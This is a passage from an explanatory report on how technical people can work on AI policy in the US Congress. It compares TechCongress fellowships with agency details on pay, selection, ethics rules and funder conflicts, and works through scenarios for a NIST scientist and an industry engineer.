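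The TechCongress fellowship has two tracks, with the following terms for the 2027 class (TechCongress, 2026). Senior fellows need at least eight years of work or postgraduate study. They serve from January to December and receive $100,600, up from $96,750 in 2026. Early-career fellows have two to six years of experience, which can include a graduate degree. They serve from January to October and receive $6,500 a month, or $65,000 in total. Both groups can also claim up to $425 a month towards health insurance and up to $4,000 for moving and the first month's housing.

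Neither track is specifically for AI. TechCongress launched an *AI Security Fellowship* in 2024, but that fellowship was for work in federal agencies rather than Congress and no longer takes applications.

TechCongress applicants must be U.S. citizens or eligible for DACA, the programme for people brought to the country as children without legal status. They don't need government experience or a security clearance. They submit a résumé with their name removed, a technology policy memo and two essays, and the strongest candidates then have two interviews. Selection takes eight to ten weeks, according to TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources*.

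Fellows then have to find an office themselves. They spend most of January in training, and TechCongress introduces them to offices that might want a fellow. The programme's guidance allows three weeks for the search, but in 2026 it ran through February and March (TechCongress, 2026). A senior fellow may therefore spend only nine or ten of the twelve months working in an office.

TechCongress tells applicants that no fellow has ever failed to find a placement, but that statement dates from when it had placed 95 people. Sixteen fellows arrived in January 2026, and the programme announced offices for 15 of them. Its website lists the other fellow without an office and doesn't explain why, so that person may have withdrawn.

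### What fellows do, and where they go next

TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* (2026) lists 15 fellows, nine of whom work at least partly on AI. For example, one covers AI, copyright and surveillance for the House Judiciary Committee's minority staff, and another covers AI and semiconductors for the House select committee on China. Ten fellows are in personal offices, where detailees generally can't go. The other five are with House committees, but none is at Science or Energy and Commerce, the two main House committees for civilian AI policy. Earlier fellows have served at both.

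Fellows also helped to organise the Senate hearing with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to TechCongress' *Our Impact*. TechCongress (2025) lists fellows' support for Senator John Thune's 2023 AI bill, which would have required companies to assess the effects of their AI systems but didn't become law. These are the programme's own descriptions, and "helping" or "supporting" could mean a lot of work or very little.

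The best account of fellows' daily work is Shorr's *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* (2018), an evaluation that TechCongress commissioned. Shorr interviewed ten fellows and seven of their supervisors. Seven of the fellows had worked on letters to agencies or companies, six on hearings and only two on bills. Many arrived knowing almost nothing about policymaking but could take on real responsibility within about two months. The evaluation is better evidence of what fellows do than of how much difference they make, because Shorr wasn't looking for weaknesses in the programme and the interviews are eight years old.

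Shorr found that fellows were especially useful in meetings with companies and lobbyists, where they could tell when a technical claim was wrong. Committee staff told Mills and Selin much the same about detailees. An office that mainly wants this kind of help could get it from either, but a detailee would be the better choice if it needs to know how NIST would carry out a new law.

By December 2025, 35 of about 130 TechCongress fellows (27%) had become full-time congressional staff, according to TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). The rate was higher for the 2025 class, in which five of 14 fellows stayed, two of them on committees. One of the five now handles AI for Senator Cynthia Lummis.

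TechCongress' guidance for applicants says that about a third of fellows stay in government, a third go to think tanks or other nonprofits, and a third return to industry in jobs closer to policy. But its *About Us* page says over two-thirds stay in the "public sector". These figures are consistent only if the second counts nonprofits as public sector, so one in three is the safer estimate of how many fellows stay in government. There appears to be no comparable figure for detailees.

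### The two routes side by side

| | Detail | TechCongress fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Federal employees whose agency will lend them | U.S. citizens and DACA-eligible people with technical experience |
| Who chooses | The committee, often asking for someone by name; the agency and the chamber's supervising committee must agree | TechCongress picks the fellows, then fellows and offices choose each other |
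| Who pays | The home agency, or the committee if it reimburses the agency | TechCongress |
| Pay | The person's federal salary; GS-14 in Washington starts at about $144,000 in 2026 | $100,600 for senior fellows; $65,000 over ten months for early-career fellows |
| Length | At most 12 months in the House; typically 12 in the Senate | 12 or 10 months, including training and the office search |
| Where | A committee | A committee or a personal office |
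| Supervision | Committee staff direct the work; the agency remains the employer | A senior staffer in the host office |
| Ethics rules | The Senate code in the Senate; a less clear mix of House and agency rules in the House | House or Senate staff rules, plus limits on work that benefits the sponsor |
| Knowledge on arrival | A technical field and how an agency works | A technical field, often with little knowledge of government |
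| Afterwards | Return to the agency | No guaranteed job |

### Whose side might they take?

Both chambers generally ban private support for official work, including free labour. The House allows detailees and fellows under separate exceptions. The House Committee on Ethics lets offices accept help from government agencies. It also lets them accept fellows if the programme mainly educates the fellow and doesn't give special interests an undue advantage. TechCongress fits this description fairly well. Khan, who helps run it, compares the fellowship to a master's degree in Congress.

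The House also bars fellows from duties that would benefit their sponsor or employer. A drug company could pay its scientist to spend a year with the Science Committee, but she couldn't work on legislation that would directly benefit the company. The committee admits, though, that the House can't technically enforce its rules against people it doesn't employ.

The Senate's rule is similar. Fellows whose money comes mainly from one company, person or industry may not work on issues related to that funder's interests, according to the Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts*. If a privately paid fellow stays more than four weeks, the supervisor must publicly report who is paying and how much.

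Offices haven't always followed these rules. *The Insidious (and Totally Legal?) Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, reports that about 27% of the 2,014 Senate fellowship forms on file in April 2016 didn't give the source of the fellow's pay. The House had no forms to check.

The argument over AI fellows began in October 2023, when Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, a funder backed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, agencies and think tanks. According to Fortune's (2023) summary of the report, critics feared that these fellows would draw attention to AI's long-term risks and away from rules that would constrain AI companies now. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had also funded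 a separate group of AI fellows in Congress, run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

Much of the criticism was about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which runs its own fellowship. POGO's Tim Stretton called it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies their funder cares about. Horizon replied that its fellowship doesn't pursue particular policy goals or screen applicants for ideology, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

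They partly disagree about what counts as an interest. If only money counts, a foundation that wants Congress to take AI risks seriously has no more of a conflict than any other charity with policy views. If policy goals count too, almost any fellow whose funder cares about AI has a conflict. Moskovitz also had a financial interest here, because he owned part of Anthropic. He moved the stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict, and Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving that November, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*.

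TechCongress has stronger protections against this problem than the rules require. It takes no money from technology companies or other corporations, and no funder provides more than a quarter of its budget. It says its funders play no part in selecting or placing fellows. It takes no policy positions and has recently placed equal numbers of fellows with each party. Organisations with roots in the industry can still be involved. The Filecoin Foundation for the Decentralized Web, a nonprofit linked to a cryptocurrency project, began working with TechCongress in 2022, according to the foundation's *How to Make an Impact on Tech Policy* (2023).

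Fellows' own careers seem a more likely source of bias than TechCongress's funders. TechCongress's *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows* lists people who worked at Google, Meta, LinkedIn and GitHub, and about a third of fellows go back to industry. A fellow who hopes to work for an AI company next year has a reason to go easy on it. Fellows must sign a conflict-of-interest statement, but their stipends are too low to trigger the Senate's public financial disclosure rule, so the public may never find out what AI stocks they own.

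Some of POGO's most worrying examples closely resemble details. Sandia National Laboratories, which a contractor runs for the Energy Department, paid an employee $124,000 while she worked for the Senate committee that oversees the labs. A Sandia spokesman said its fellows never work on issues that affect the labs, but an earlier fellow had written that the lab benefits from having someone who can turn politics into "opportunities for the lab". Like detailees, those fellows had an employer with business before Congress, and many would return to it. A TechCongress fellow who has resigned from their old job is more independent in this respect, though a detailee's likely bias is at least obvious to everyone on the committee.

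### A GS-14 scientist at NIST

Suppose it is December 2026 and a NIST scientist who evaluates AI models wants to work for Congress. The scientist earns a GS-14 salary, or the equivalent in NIST's own pay system.

The scientist should try for a detail first. Any House detail that started now would end on January 3, so they should aim for the new Congress. Over the next few weeks, they could talk to staff they have already helped at House Science or Senate Commerce. They should also find out whether their supervisor would let them go and what NIST's internal rules require. If a committee is interested, its new chair can write to the agency early in 2027. No published figures show how long approval takes, but a spring start seems realistic.

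The scientist's pay wouldn't change, though they might have to sell AI stocks. Afterwards they would return to NIST with much better contacts in Congress. If they later left government, post-employment law would treat them as a former employee of both NIST and the committee, so they should get ethics advice before taking a job that involves lobbying either one.

The alternative is to leave NIST and join a committee's permanent staff. This winter is a good time because Democrats are taking over both chambers and their committee staffs will grow. Newhouse (2026) reports in *Former federal employees urged to apply for thousands of congressional staff jobs* that lawmakers and experts on Congress want former agency employees to apply for the thousands of jobs opening up. They argue that these employees can improve oversight and help programmes work better.

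Direct hiring also involves much less paperwork than a detail. The Committee on House Administration requires only that the payroll office receive the chair's form and the new employee's documents two business days before the start date. The hiring committee also needs an open position under its staff ceiling and the money to pay for it. Until the House passes its committee funding resolution, or until March 31 if that comes first, most committees get 9% of last year's budget each month. This is slightly more than they had per month last year, so they can hire in January, but some may wait until they know their full budget.

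The chair would set the scientist's salary, which could be higher or lower than at NIST. The bigger drawback is that the scientist would give up their civil service job and could lose the new one if the chair left or the majority changed. The job would also be partisan. *AI policy in the US government*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, warns that ties to one party, including donations, can shut people out of many jobs with the other.

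A TechCongress fellowship makes less sense for this scientist. Applications for 2027 have closed, so the earliest start is January 2028. At current rates, the stipend would be about $43,000 below the lowest GS-14 salary in Washington. The scientist would also have to resign or get unpaid leave, and should ask NIST's ethics office whether they could accept an outside stipend while on leave. The fellowship could still be worthwhile if NIST refuses the detail, or if the scientist wants to work for a particular member and is ready to leave the agency anyway.

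### A machine-learning engineer in industry

An engineer with eight years' experience who earns $250,000 a year in salary and stock would take a pay cut of $149,400, or about 60%, for a senior fellowship at the current rate. The engineer might also lose any unvested stock. The $250,000 figure is only an illustration, but the drop in income will be large for most people at AI companies.

A fellow could ask their employer for a year's leave instead of resigning. That would protect the job, but the House doesn't allow fellows to do work that benefits their employer. For someone on leave from a large AI company, this could rule out much of AI policy. Resigning would leave them freer to work on it, although any stock they kept could still create a conflict of interest.

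The engineer also has to wait. Applications for January 2028 open in summer 2027. If TechCongress keeps to its usual calendar, the engineer will hear back in the autumn, start in January and join an office in February or March 2028, more than a year from now. They could use the time to write about AI policy and get to know congressional staff, which would help with the application and the office search.

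The engineer has quicker options. IEEE-USA, the U.S. arm of an engineers' professional association, pays members to spend a year advising Congress or the State Department. The last deadline was January 9, according to IEEE-USA's *2026-2027 Fellowship Applications Due Friday, 9 January 2026*, so the next one could be weeks away. The engineer can also apply for congressional jobs now. Committee jobs are competitive, and 80,000 Hours says a common path is to start in the personal office of a member who is active on AI and move to a committee later. That would probably work better for an engineer with no policy experience than applying directly to committees.

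The engineer could also join an agency and try for a detail later, but this is a slow way into Congress. They would first have to get hired and then become useful enough for a committee to ask for them, so the agency job would have to be worth doing for its own sake. 80,000 Hours generally advises against low-level civil service jobs as a first step into AI policy, though it is more positive about people who can enter at a senior level.

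After a fellowship, the engineer could look for a job in Congress, an agency or a think tank, or go back to industry. Early fellows became a deputy assistant secretary at the Commerce Department and policy director of the Defense Department's AI centre, Moore said in New America's *Bringing Tech Talent to the Halls of Congress*. Timing could help a senior fellow in the 2028 class, whose fellowship would end in December 2028, just as offices hire for the Congress that starts in January 2029. TechCongress currently offers an extra month's stipend to cover the job search. An early-career fellow would finish in October, before the election determines whether many offices will still exist in January.
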